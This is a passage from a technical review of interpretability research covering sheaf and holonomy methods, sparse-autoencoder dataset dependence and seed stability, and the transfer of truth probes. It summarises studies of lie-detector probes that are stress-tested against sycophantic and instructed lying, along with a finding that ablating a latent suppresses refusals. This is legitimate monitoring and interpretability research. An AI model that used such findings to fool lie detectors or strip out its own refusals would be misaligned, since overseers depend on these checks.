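A more basic problem is that the holonomy score multiplies matrices that use different axes, without converting between them. Q takes coordinates in chart u to coordinates in chart v, and Pᵀ takes them back to u, so the matrix g = PᵀQ maps chart u to itself. But the loop product uses g as a map from u to v and multiplies it by the next link's matrix, which maps chart v to itself.

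This matters because PCA doesn't determine the sign of an axis. If d is a direction of greatest variation, so is −d, and the software has to pick one. A genuine holonomy doesn't depend on that choice. For this score, take charts A, B and C with two axes each, and suppose the three matrices are

- from A to B: a rotation by 30°
- from B to C: a rotation by −30°
- from C to A: the identity

The rotations cancel, so H is the identity and the score is 0. If we reverse one axis in chart B, the matrix from A to B stays the same, because it begins and ends in A. The matrix from B to C describes the same rotation in mirrored coordinates, so it becomes a rotation by 30°. The product is now a rotation by 60°, and the score is 0.71, even though the activations and regions have not changed.

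Javidnia refitted the charts with five different seeds, and mean holonomy stayed between 0.545 and 0.558. But PCA software usually fixes signs by a convention, so these runs may not have tested whether holonomy depends on the signs. The average over 84 loops can also stay stable while individual loops' scores change.

Multiplying the Q matrices alone would remove the problem, since each ends in the chart where the next begins. But a nonzero holonomy would still not rule out a global dictionary. For example, three planes through the origin of ordinary space could have perpendiculars 60° apart, with the activations on each overlap spread equally in all directions. Each Q then rotates one plane onto the next about their shared line. After a full circuit, the axes have turned by 31.6°, even though three fixed directions in space describe every point. One could exclude this effect by comparing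 the product of the Qs around the loop with the product of the Ps, which is also a 31.6° rotation in this example.

Javidnia lists further limitations. The transition maps are linear, and some regions may need curved ones. Non-trivial holonomy rules out consistent axes only for the fitted maps and the chosen P, and doesn't prove the underlying space is twisted. The paper also leaves open whether high scores make any practical difference, such as whether a latent found in one region fails in another.

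### Paraphrases as overlaps

We can compare activations that ought to agree because the sentences that produced them mean the same thing, instead of dividing up activation space. Grant and Wang (2026) do this with a cellular sheaf in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine learning conference.

A cellular sheaf starts from a graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by edges. It assigns a vector space to each node and each edge, and a linear "restriction map" from each node's space to the space of every edge that meets it. A vector at a node is a local description, and the restriction map extracts the part that a neighbour should share. For an edge e between u and v, the disagreement is

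(δx)_e = F_v x_v − F_u x_u

where F_u and F_v are the restriction maps into that edge's space. The sheaf Laplacian is the matrix L = δᵀδ, and xᵀLx is the sum of the squared disagreements over all edges. The vectors with Lx = 0 are the descriptions that agree everywhere, and they form H⁰. As before, H¹ is non-zero if some assignment of vectors to the edges is not the disagreement δx of any description x.

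The Möbius strip in three pieces gives a small example. Let each piece have one number, a, b or c, and let the comparison between C and A reverse the sign. The total disagreement is

(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c + a)²

and the eigenvalues of L are 1, 1 and 4. None is zero, so the only description that agrees everywhere is a = b = c = 0. Without the reversal the eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3, and any three equal numbers agree. The smallest eigenvalue measures how much disagreement must remain in the best non-zero description.

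In the workshop paper's graph, each node is a sentence and each edge joins two paraphrases, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower". Grant and Wang took 200 pairs from a collection of news paraphrases and averaged each sentence's activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. All the restriction maps are the same projection to 128 dimensions. If Δᵢ is the projected difference between the sentences of pair i, the matrix they analyse is

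K = (1/N) Σᵢ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ

The paper calls the 20 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues H⁰, because paraphrases barely differ along them, and calls the 20 with the largest eigenvalues H¹. The method amounts to a PCA of the differences between paraphrases.

These "H¹ directions" are not an obstruction in the strict sense. The graph consists of separate pairs, so it has no loops. We can produce any disagreements on the edges by setting one sentence of each pair to zero and choosing a suitable vector for the other. The true H¹ is therefore zero for every model. Grant and Wang state this in the workshop paper, and they add in an extended version from October 2026 that K is a summary of the disagreements, not the sheaf Laplacian itself.

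The directions may still be useful. In the workshop paper, Grant and Wang tried to identify which of 200 facts a sentence expressed, using only the 20 H⁰ directions. Accuracy was 60–68% in five models, compared with 34–70% for 20 random directions, which did slightly better than the H⁰ directions on Mistral 7B. The extended version uses a harder test whose wrong answers concern the same relation, such as the capital of another country. On this test, the H⁰ directions averaged 82% over eight models, random directions 51% and the full activations about 65%.

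Activations also vary most along the directions where paraphrases differ most, and these directions have a large effect on the output. Grant and Wang found that, in nine models, setting the coordinates that differed most between paraphrases to zero changed the output 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as setting control coordinates to zero. They note that the controls had only 13–53% of the total variability, so part of the difference comes from removing more of the activation.

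### Loops through layers and facts

An obstruction in H¹ requires loops. The workshop paper built some by joining sentences whose GPT-2 activations were close together. H¹ was non-zero in 8 of 25 settings, but Grant and Wang found that random points gave a non-zero H¹ about as often.

The extended version forms loops from layers. Two paraphrases at two neighbouring layers make a square, and Grant and Wang ask whether moving to the next layer and then to the paraphrase gives the same result as doing so in the other order. Each layer has its own PCA coordinates. The edge between two paraphrases holds their difference in those coordinates. The edge between two layers holds the error that remains after the best orthogonal matrix R has converted the lower layer's coordinates into the upper layer's. Let d be the difference between the paraphrases in the lower layer and d′ the difference in the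 upper one. The values around the square add up to

d + (d′ − Rd) − d′ = d − Rd

Grant and Wang then calculate the "harmonic mass", the share of the squared edge values that no assignment of vectors to the nodes can account for. For two layers it was about 0.0001 in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.079 in Llama 2 7B. Random edge values would give 0.25 on average. Across six models, harmonic mass had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how easily a random push to the activations made the model lose facts. They note that they would need more models to use the score for prediction.

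This score also depends on the arbitrary signs of the PCA axes. Suppose two layers have identical activations and one PCA coordinate each. If both axes point the same way, R is 1 and the harmonic mass is zero. If the software reverses the axis in the upper layer, R is −1, the sum around the square becomes 2d, and the harmonic mass rises to one half. The score changes because it again adds values from two charts without converting them to common axes. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect how their PCA axes happen to line up from layer to layer.

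Grant and Wang also measured holonomy on loops that connect the paraphrases of a fact, and facts that share a relation. They gave each node its own axes and used the best orthogonal matrix on each edge. Their results lie between about 0.63 and 0.78 when divided by √(2k), as in Javidnia's score. No model differed significantly from a control with shuffled paraphrases, so a holonomy score well below 1 is compatible with loops that have nothing to do with meaning.

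### Loops of inputs

Holonomy can also be measured along a loop of gradually changing inputs. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) do this for image classifiers in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*. They place 12 points on a small circle around a test image and record the network's activations at each point. For each step along the circle, they collect nearby activations from a fixed pool and find the rotation that best aligns the cloud at the start of the step with the cloud at its end. The product of the 12 rotations is the holonomy.

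The published algorithm, however, uses the same cloud for both ends of the step. It finds the activations nearest to the step's midpoint and subtracts one common centre. The best rotation from a cloud to itself is no rotation, so the holonomy is the identity for every network. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis prove that a linear network scores zero, but their proof uses only the fact that the clouds coincide, so it applies equally to nonlinear networks.

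The measurements fit this explanation. Scores on handwritten digits and small photographs were mostly a few ten-millionths, on a scale from 0 to 1. In separate tests in the paper, a loop shrunk to a single point scored 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ and a linear network scored 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. One would expect rounding errors of about this size. One small network reached 3 × 10⁻⁴, perhaps because rounding errors grow when a cloud is almost flat in some directions.

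When Sevetlidis and Pavlidis chose separate neighbours for the two ends of each step, the score rose to 0.222. They regard the rise as an error caused by mismatched neighbours, and they are probably right, since the alignment then pairs activations that have no particular relation to each other. Javidnia's regression avoids both faults by describing the same activations in two different charts.

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (July 2026) tests whether holonomy is concentrated where a language model represents meaning. Its loops lie in planes spanned by the directions of SAE latents in Gemma. The researchers preregistered the prediction that planes of latents active at a loop's starting point would have more holonomy than matched planes of mixed latents. They found that the active planes had less. The cause remains unknown, but the result is a reason not to treat holonomy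 as a sign of meaningful structure.

### A control with a known answer

To make the measurement convincing, we need data for which we already know whether a global dictionary exists. We could get realistic data of this kind by training a single SAE on all 200,000 of Javidnia's activations and replacing each activation x with its reconstruction x̂. One dictionary would then describe every region exactly, while the features would still occur together much as they do in real text. We would keep the same clusters, refit the charts and repeat every later step.

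If the reconstructions also scored about 0.55, the original score would not be evidence against a global dictionary. If they scored much lower, the difference would have to come from what the SAE failed to reconstruct, which could be structure that needs local dictionaries or noise. Adding random noise of the same size and shape to the reconstructions would help separate the two.

The method should also detect a twist that we know is there. We could generate activations from charts arranged like a Möbius strip, with the same number of points and the same noise as in the real data, and check that loops around the strip score higher than loops that can shrink to a point. If the method missed this twist, we could not use it to claim that a model has none.

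Finally, reversing randomly chosen PCA axes should leave every loop's score unchanged. This check needs no new activations, and a proof can replace it. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (2026), which studies networks that pass information along the edges of a graph through learned restriction maps, proves that its loop measure does not depend on the choice of axes. The paper makes strict claims about holonomy only for networks whose maps are rotations of a plane.

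## Do dictionaries and probes fitted on one kind of text hold on another?

Researchers can treat each kind of text as a region instead of clustering activations into charts. For example, they can fit an interpretation to chat conversations and test it on encyclopaedia articles. The test needs no transition maps because it checks whether the same direction or dictionary works on the new text.

### One neuron, several meanings

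Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran such a test while trying to find out what individual neurons detect in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave the model 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, novels and two collections of Wikipedia text, which produced one final-layer activation of 768 numbers per sentence. For each neuron they chose, they read the ten sentences that activated it most.

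The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia collections began with dates and mostly described historical events. Those from the novels described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list suggested a clear but different interpretation of the neuron.

Annotators judged lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list was a direction's top ten or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons and 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions, but in only 14% of the randomly drawn lists. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

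Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the shape of activation space. The four collections occupy different regions, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different part of the space in each collection. Sentences with similar content also lie close together, so the top ten in any collection tend to resemble one another.

A global concept becomes more common along a direction from any starting point, while a dataset-level concept does so only within one dataset's region. A local concept is a cluster with no direction of its own. To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and counted a word in each group. In a single collection, the count rose at every step or fell at every step for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The count did so in all four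 collections for only 1.9% of pairs.

Some of these directions seem to be global. For 1.6% of pairs, which is most of the 1.9%, the count moved the same way in all four collections. If the changes were unrelated across collections, only one pair in eight would agree.

A neuron's value is defined for every input, so it is already a global coordinate, and the illusion is not an obstruction to gluing. The labels fail to combine because each one describes a cluster of sentences at the edge of one region rather than what the neuron measures.

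### Dictionaries and their training text

The directions an SAE learns depend on the text it is trained on. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They used chatbot conversations for one and the Pile, a broad collection of web pages, books and other documents, for the other. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and the same training settings. The table gives the share of the activations' variance that each SAE reconstructed and its average number of active latents.

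| Trained on | Tested on | Variance explained | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 57 |
| Pile | Chat | 75.4% | 75 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.8% | 63 |
| Chat | Pile | 74.2% | 71 |

Each SAE uses more latents and explains five to seven percentage points less variance outside its own kind of text. The loss can be much larger for a single concept. Kissane and colleagues computed a "refusal direction", the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, and tried to rebuild it from a few latents. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than one latent from the chat SAE. Removing the chat SAE latent most similar to the refusal direction from the model's activations also suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the direction itself.

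The likely reason is that harmful requests are rare in the Pile, so a latent for them would do little to reduce the training loss. The closest latent in the Pile SAE seems to respond to mentions of harm in general. The training text also mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on chat text using the base model, which had no chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the Pile using the chat model.

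These results suggest that each dictionary's limited latents mainly represent what was common in its own training text. A single dictionary might still cover both kinds of text, and Kissane and colleagues expect that a much wider SAE trained on diverse text might do so. They trained only one SAE per dataset, so the random seed may account for part of the 32-to-1 gap.

Training on a single domain exploits the same effect. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions using Google's Gemma 2 models. On medical text, these explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope, a set of general-purpose SAEs for the same models. A linear map also predicted less of the medical SAEs' remaining error, which suggests they missed fewer linear features. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis, while Gemma Scope's latents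 on the same text included one for the word "often". Some of the gain may come from the uniform format of the questions rather than their medical content.

A dictionary trained on narrow text can miss features that one trained on broader text captures. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared the two on words with several meanings. SAEs trained on sentences from the test's own dataset had higher precision, but SAEs trained on general web text had higher recall.

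Combining a general dictionary with a domain-specific one can keep most of the advantages of each. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) leaves a general SAE unchanged and trains a second one on what the first fails to reconstruct in a new domain. Adding such an SAE for chemistry, Russian text or United Nations debates changed the scores on general text by less than 1%. The UN SAE still worked well when all three were used together. The added SAEs are compatible here because each was trained to complement the same general SAE.

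A latent may not keep its meaning on new kinds of text, even when reconstruction is good. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* searched Gemma 2 for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. Only some of them carried over to new kinds of question, and within a single domain ordinary probes did better than the latents.

### One dictionary with several experts

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, train dictionaries for many regions at once. Their Switch SAE consists of N small SAEs, called experts, and a router that chooses one of them for each activation x. The router computes a probability for each expert:

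p(x) = softmax(W(x − b))

Here W and b are learned, and softmax converts a list of numbers into probabilities. Only the most probable expert, i, processes the activation, and the reconstruction is

x̂ = pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x − b_pre) + b_pre

where Eᵢ is the expert's output and b_pre is a constant that all the experts share. Multiplying by pᵢ allows the reconstruction error to train the router as well as the expert. The regions are therefore learned, not fixed in advance.

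Without a further constraint, the router might send everything to one expert. Training therefore adds a penalty proportional to

N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of activations that expert i receives and Pᵢ is its average probability. With 16 experts, this sum is 1 if the router uses them all equally and 16 if it always chooses the same one with certainty.

The design saves computation because most experts are idle at any moment. But an expert cannot use another expert's latents, so a feature that occurs in several regions needs a copy in each. Mudide and colleagues found that 5–10% of the latents in Switch SAEs had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9) elsewhere in the dictionary, while an ordinary TopK SAE had none. At equal total width, the Switch SAE also reconstructed slightly less of the variance (98.7% against 98.9% in layer 8 of GPT-2, and 95.5% against 96.1% in Gemma 2 2B).

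Duplicate latents waste capacity, but they show where the experts' dictionaries agree. Latents without duplicates are harder to interpret, because their features may occur in only one region or the experts may have divided the same features differently. Counting duplicates can't distinguish these cases.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, reduce the duplication by making the regions overlap. At least two experts process each activation, and only the largest latent values across all of them are kept. A second copy of a latent then adds little, because both copies may be available for the same activation. They also amplify the differences between each expert's encoder weights. Compared with earlier expert SAEs, the two changes together cut duplication by 99% and reconstruction error by 24%.

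The experts also became more specialised when two or more of them processed each activation. A few experts then handled most of a set of 1,500 past-tense verbs, whereas the router spread these verbs fairly evenly over the experts when only one processed each activation.

### Probes for truth

A probe is a single direction, so it is simpler to test on new text than a dictionary. Most of the evidence concerns probes for truth, correct answers or lies. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false example higher.

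Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using seven sets of questions on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes transferred well between sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly to biology and mathematics. Two of the general-knowledge probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports even lower similarities in five models. Among directions fitted to three tasks, no cosine similarity was above 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value.

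A single probe can still work across subjects when the best probes for each subject are perpendicular. Suppose correct and incorrect answers about history lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those about mathematics lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best probe for each subject is at chance on the other, but the direction (1, 1) separates correct from incorrect answers in both. The results of Azizian and colleagues are consistent with this. A single probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, as did the sum of the separate probes, so one probe is nearly adequate for these tasks. But when they trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially.

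A low cosine can also be misleading because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The cosine between the probes is −0.92, but the second axis barely affects their scores, which have a correlation of 0.995, so the probes are almost interchangeable on this data.

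Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that corrects for this:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. In Llama 3.3 70B, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is almost perfect on that data, a probe that agrees with it must also do well.

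### Shared and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and found that probes trained on any one of them transferred well to the others. The probes mostly failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to match a user's opinion (sycophancy). In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against expectations. Yet one probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

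Ying and colleagues tested whether shared and domain-specific directions coexist. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. The first probe's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a simulated insider-trading task. After removing several shared directions, including some common to only a few domains, they trained probes on single domains. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

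A mixture therefore describes the results better than a single truth direction or a separate one for each domain. Ying and colleagues also estimated how much of the truth information each group of domains shares. The estimates were largest for directions shared by three to six domains.

### Why a probe fails to transfer

When a probe fails on new text, the model may represent the concept differently in that text. The probe may instead have learned another feature that coincided with the concept in its training data, or the training data may have been too narrow to identify a direction that works on both kinds of text.

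Researchers can detect a feature that coincides with a concept by building data in which the two point opposite ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for truth. In one test, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this instruction by appearing in round brackets, while a wrong answer appears in square ones. In another test, the false answer is the more likely one, and in a third, it matches the beliefs of a character the model is playing.

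They also asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther. In the table's second column, the true answers follow an ordinary prompt and the false ones follow the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by distinguishing the two prompts. In the third column, both true and false answers follow the character's prompt. All scores are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood test | Belief test | Instruction test |
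|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probe that failed to detect truth would score about 0.5. The first three probes score far below that on the instruction test, which suggests that they respond to whether an answer follows instructions. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. To separate truth from obedience, they included training cases in which the model is told to answer wrongly. The perfect scores on the right are therefore unsurprising, but the 0.976 shows that including these cases also helps with role-play.

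Other coincidences probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests on the right but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

A training sample can be too narrow if it leaves out negated statements. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated. Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained such failures in 2024 with a two-dimensional truth subspace. In a simplified version, true and false affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while true and false negated ones lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe trained only on affirmative statements would typically learn the direction (1, 1), which gives every negated statement a score of zero. Training on both kinds yields (1, 0), which separates true from false in both. If the activations had only the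 second coordinate, no linear probe could work for both kinds, and a broader sample would not help.

To test whether a probe fails because its training sample was too narrow, researchers can train it on more varied data and evaluate it on a kind of text left out of training. Results so far are mixed. Azizian and colleagues found that training on six other tasks was not enough for transfer to the one left out, but *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. In that paper's own experiments, transfer was much worse when statements took a few more steps to evaluate, even within the same subject. The model also matters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes generalised well and that more capable models represented truth more consistently across negation.

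If a probe still fails after researchers have separated coinciding features and broadened the training data, a real difference in representation becomes more likely. Comparing versions of one model can also help. Ying and colleagues tested probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Chat training seems to have moved the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods, although the sycophantic examples came from each model's own answers, so the test data differed too.

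Even directions that really differ may have similar effects on what the model does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found geometrically different directions for several kinds of refusal, but adding any of them to the activations increased refusals in much the same way.

With truth, the choice of direction did matter. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. Most domain-specific directions raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one, by about 5% on average, while the shared direction lowered them by about 7%. They suggest that a probe may find the shared direction by adding domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific directions influence the model's answers.

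## Do dictionaries trained on the same activations find the same features?

Two dictionaries trained on different kinds of text may disagree only because they had different random seeds. Researchers measure this effect by keeping the network, layer and text fixed and changing only the seed.

### From 30% to 80%

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, published by Paulo and Belrose in January 2025, made this problem widely known. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this test. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was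 30%.

Most pairs were either near-copies or almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose call latents without a real counterpart "orphans". Even when they trained dictionaries with nine different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some orphans were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, was active on short fragments inside longer words.

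Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much better agreement is possible, and report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This figure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, whereas Paulo and Belrose count the pairs above a threshold. Suppose shared latents have an average similarity of 0.95 and the others 0.4. A dictionary with 42% of its latents shared would then score 0.63, and a score of 0.80 would correspond to 73% shared.

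The metric therefore explains only part of the gap. Song and colleagues' best TopK dictionaries on Pythia 160M had 16,384 latents, with 20 active at a time, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as either number rises. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the most consistent one. Paulo and Belrose's requirement that the encoder weights match can only lower their count. Their training time should have raised it, because they used 16 times as much text and found that longer training improves agreement. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* makes such comparisons easier by reporting an average similarity, the share of latents above 0.7 and the strict two-way count.

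The two teams also disagree about which SAEs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs, the standard kind with a penalty on latent values, agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs of equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia 160M, with scores of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU. Dead latents, which are almost never active, may explain much of this. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had more of them, and training barely moves a dead latent from its random starting direction, so each one lowers the average.

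### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability separately for each latent in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, published in June 2026. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time. They then chose one SAE as an anchor and estimated the reappearance probability of each of its latents:

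p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match for latent i) / 95

Gerasimov and colleagues match latents by decoder direction alone, with the usual threshold of 0.7. They call a latent stable if p̂ᵢ, the fraction of the 95 other SAEs that contain a match, is at least 0.95 (91 or more SAEs), and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). They found that 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

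The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two of these dictionaries share roughly three-quarters of their latents on average. This gives a baseline for comparing regions. If researchers trained one such dictionary on legal text and another on conversation, they should expect about a quarter of the latents to lack a match even if the kind of text made no difference. The unmatched share would probably be higher, because all 96 SAEs were trained on the same activations in the same order, and dictionaries trained on separate datasets would not be.

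The type of SAE affects stability considerably. In the table, JumpReLU is a variant with a learned threshold for each latent, and Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
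| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose on ReLU, but the ReLU SAE also reconstructs the activations less accurately. As Gerasimov and colleagues trained the TopK SAEs for longer, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off near 8%.

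Unstable latents tend to represent spelling rather than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable latents by setting randomly chosen latents from each group to zero. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Removing stable latents still did far more harm, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

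### When the most important latents are unstable

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) seems to contradict this. Delisle and Tan ranked each latent by how much the model's prediction error rises when that latent is set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

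The cause is a single direction in activation space. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first one in a text. In GPT-2's middle layers, these values put 97% of the activations' variance along one direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. For example, it can rebuild (10, 0) using one latent with direction (1, 0) and value 10. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 8.33, also work because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training doesn't favor either solution as long as the number of active latents stays within k, so each seed may find a different one.

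Removing one latent of the pair leaves (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67), so the reconstruction has a large second coordinate that the activation lacks. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that this loss of cancellation accounts for 88–100% of the damage from removing a top-50 latent. So these latents matter to the reconstruction but don't represent anything important in the model.

A penalty on latent values breaks the tie in favor of the single latent, which has a total value of 10, compared with 16.7 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training, matches among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the top-50 figure, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But this did not make dictionaries as a whole much more consistent, as the share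 of all latents with a match stayed between 44% and 68%.

This problem probably didn't affect Gerasimov and colleagues' masking test. Their SAEs explained 89% of the variance, whereas Delisle and Tan's explained 99.6% in GPT-2, almost all of it along the dominant direction. If one direction had held 97% of the variance in Gerasimov's data too, an SAE that reconstructed it well would have explained at least 97%. Delisle and Tan also found that, across whole dictionaries, more important latents are slightly more likely to recur. The reversal affects only the top of the ranking, but researchers often choose latents from there for closer study.

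### A shared subspace

Even if an unstable latent is absent from other dictionaries, those dictionaries may describe the same part of activation space with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for evidence of this by comparing the subspaces that the unstable latents span.

They measured the size of each subspace by its effective rank, which is n for n equally strong perpendicular directions and lower if a few directions dominate. The effective rank was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80–81% for equally large sets of stable latents. The strongest directions among one seed's unstable latents described another seed's unstable latents nearly as well as they described the first seed's. A classifier trained on one seed to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions also worked almost as well on a different seed.

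Unstable latents thus occupy a recognisable but large part of activation space. An effective rank of 59–65% means roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random subspace of 475 dimensions would contain, on average, 62% of any direction's squared length. The result shows that unstable latents are not pure noise, but it does not identify small groups of latents that could replace each other.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model to test whether a shared subspace can cause instability. The model had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. When they trained TopK SAEs on these activations, the 80 generic features reappeared in almost every run. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces spanned by their latents were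 more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

The intended explanation is that each SAE learns its own axes in the plane. But a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45.6° in either direction, which makes matches in a plane easy. Three latents spread evenly around the plane would match 76% of all directions in it, and four would match every one. The low figure therefore suggests that many learned latents pointed partly out of the plane, mixing in other features. Differences in axes matter more in larger subspaces, since two random directions in ten dimensions reach a similarity of 0.7 less than 1% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic model shows one possible mechanism and doesn't prove that this mechanism causes all instability in real models.

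In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents in more crowded parts of the dictionary tend to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, since an SAE has more freedom to rearrange latents in crowded regions. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M and measured crowding as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone predicted which latents would recur, with an AUROC of 0.82. Adding five other measurements from the same training run raised this to 0.87. How often a latent is active gave an AUROC of only 0.61.

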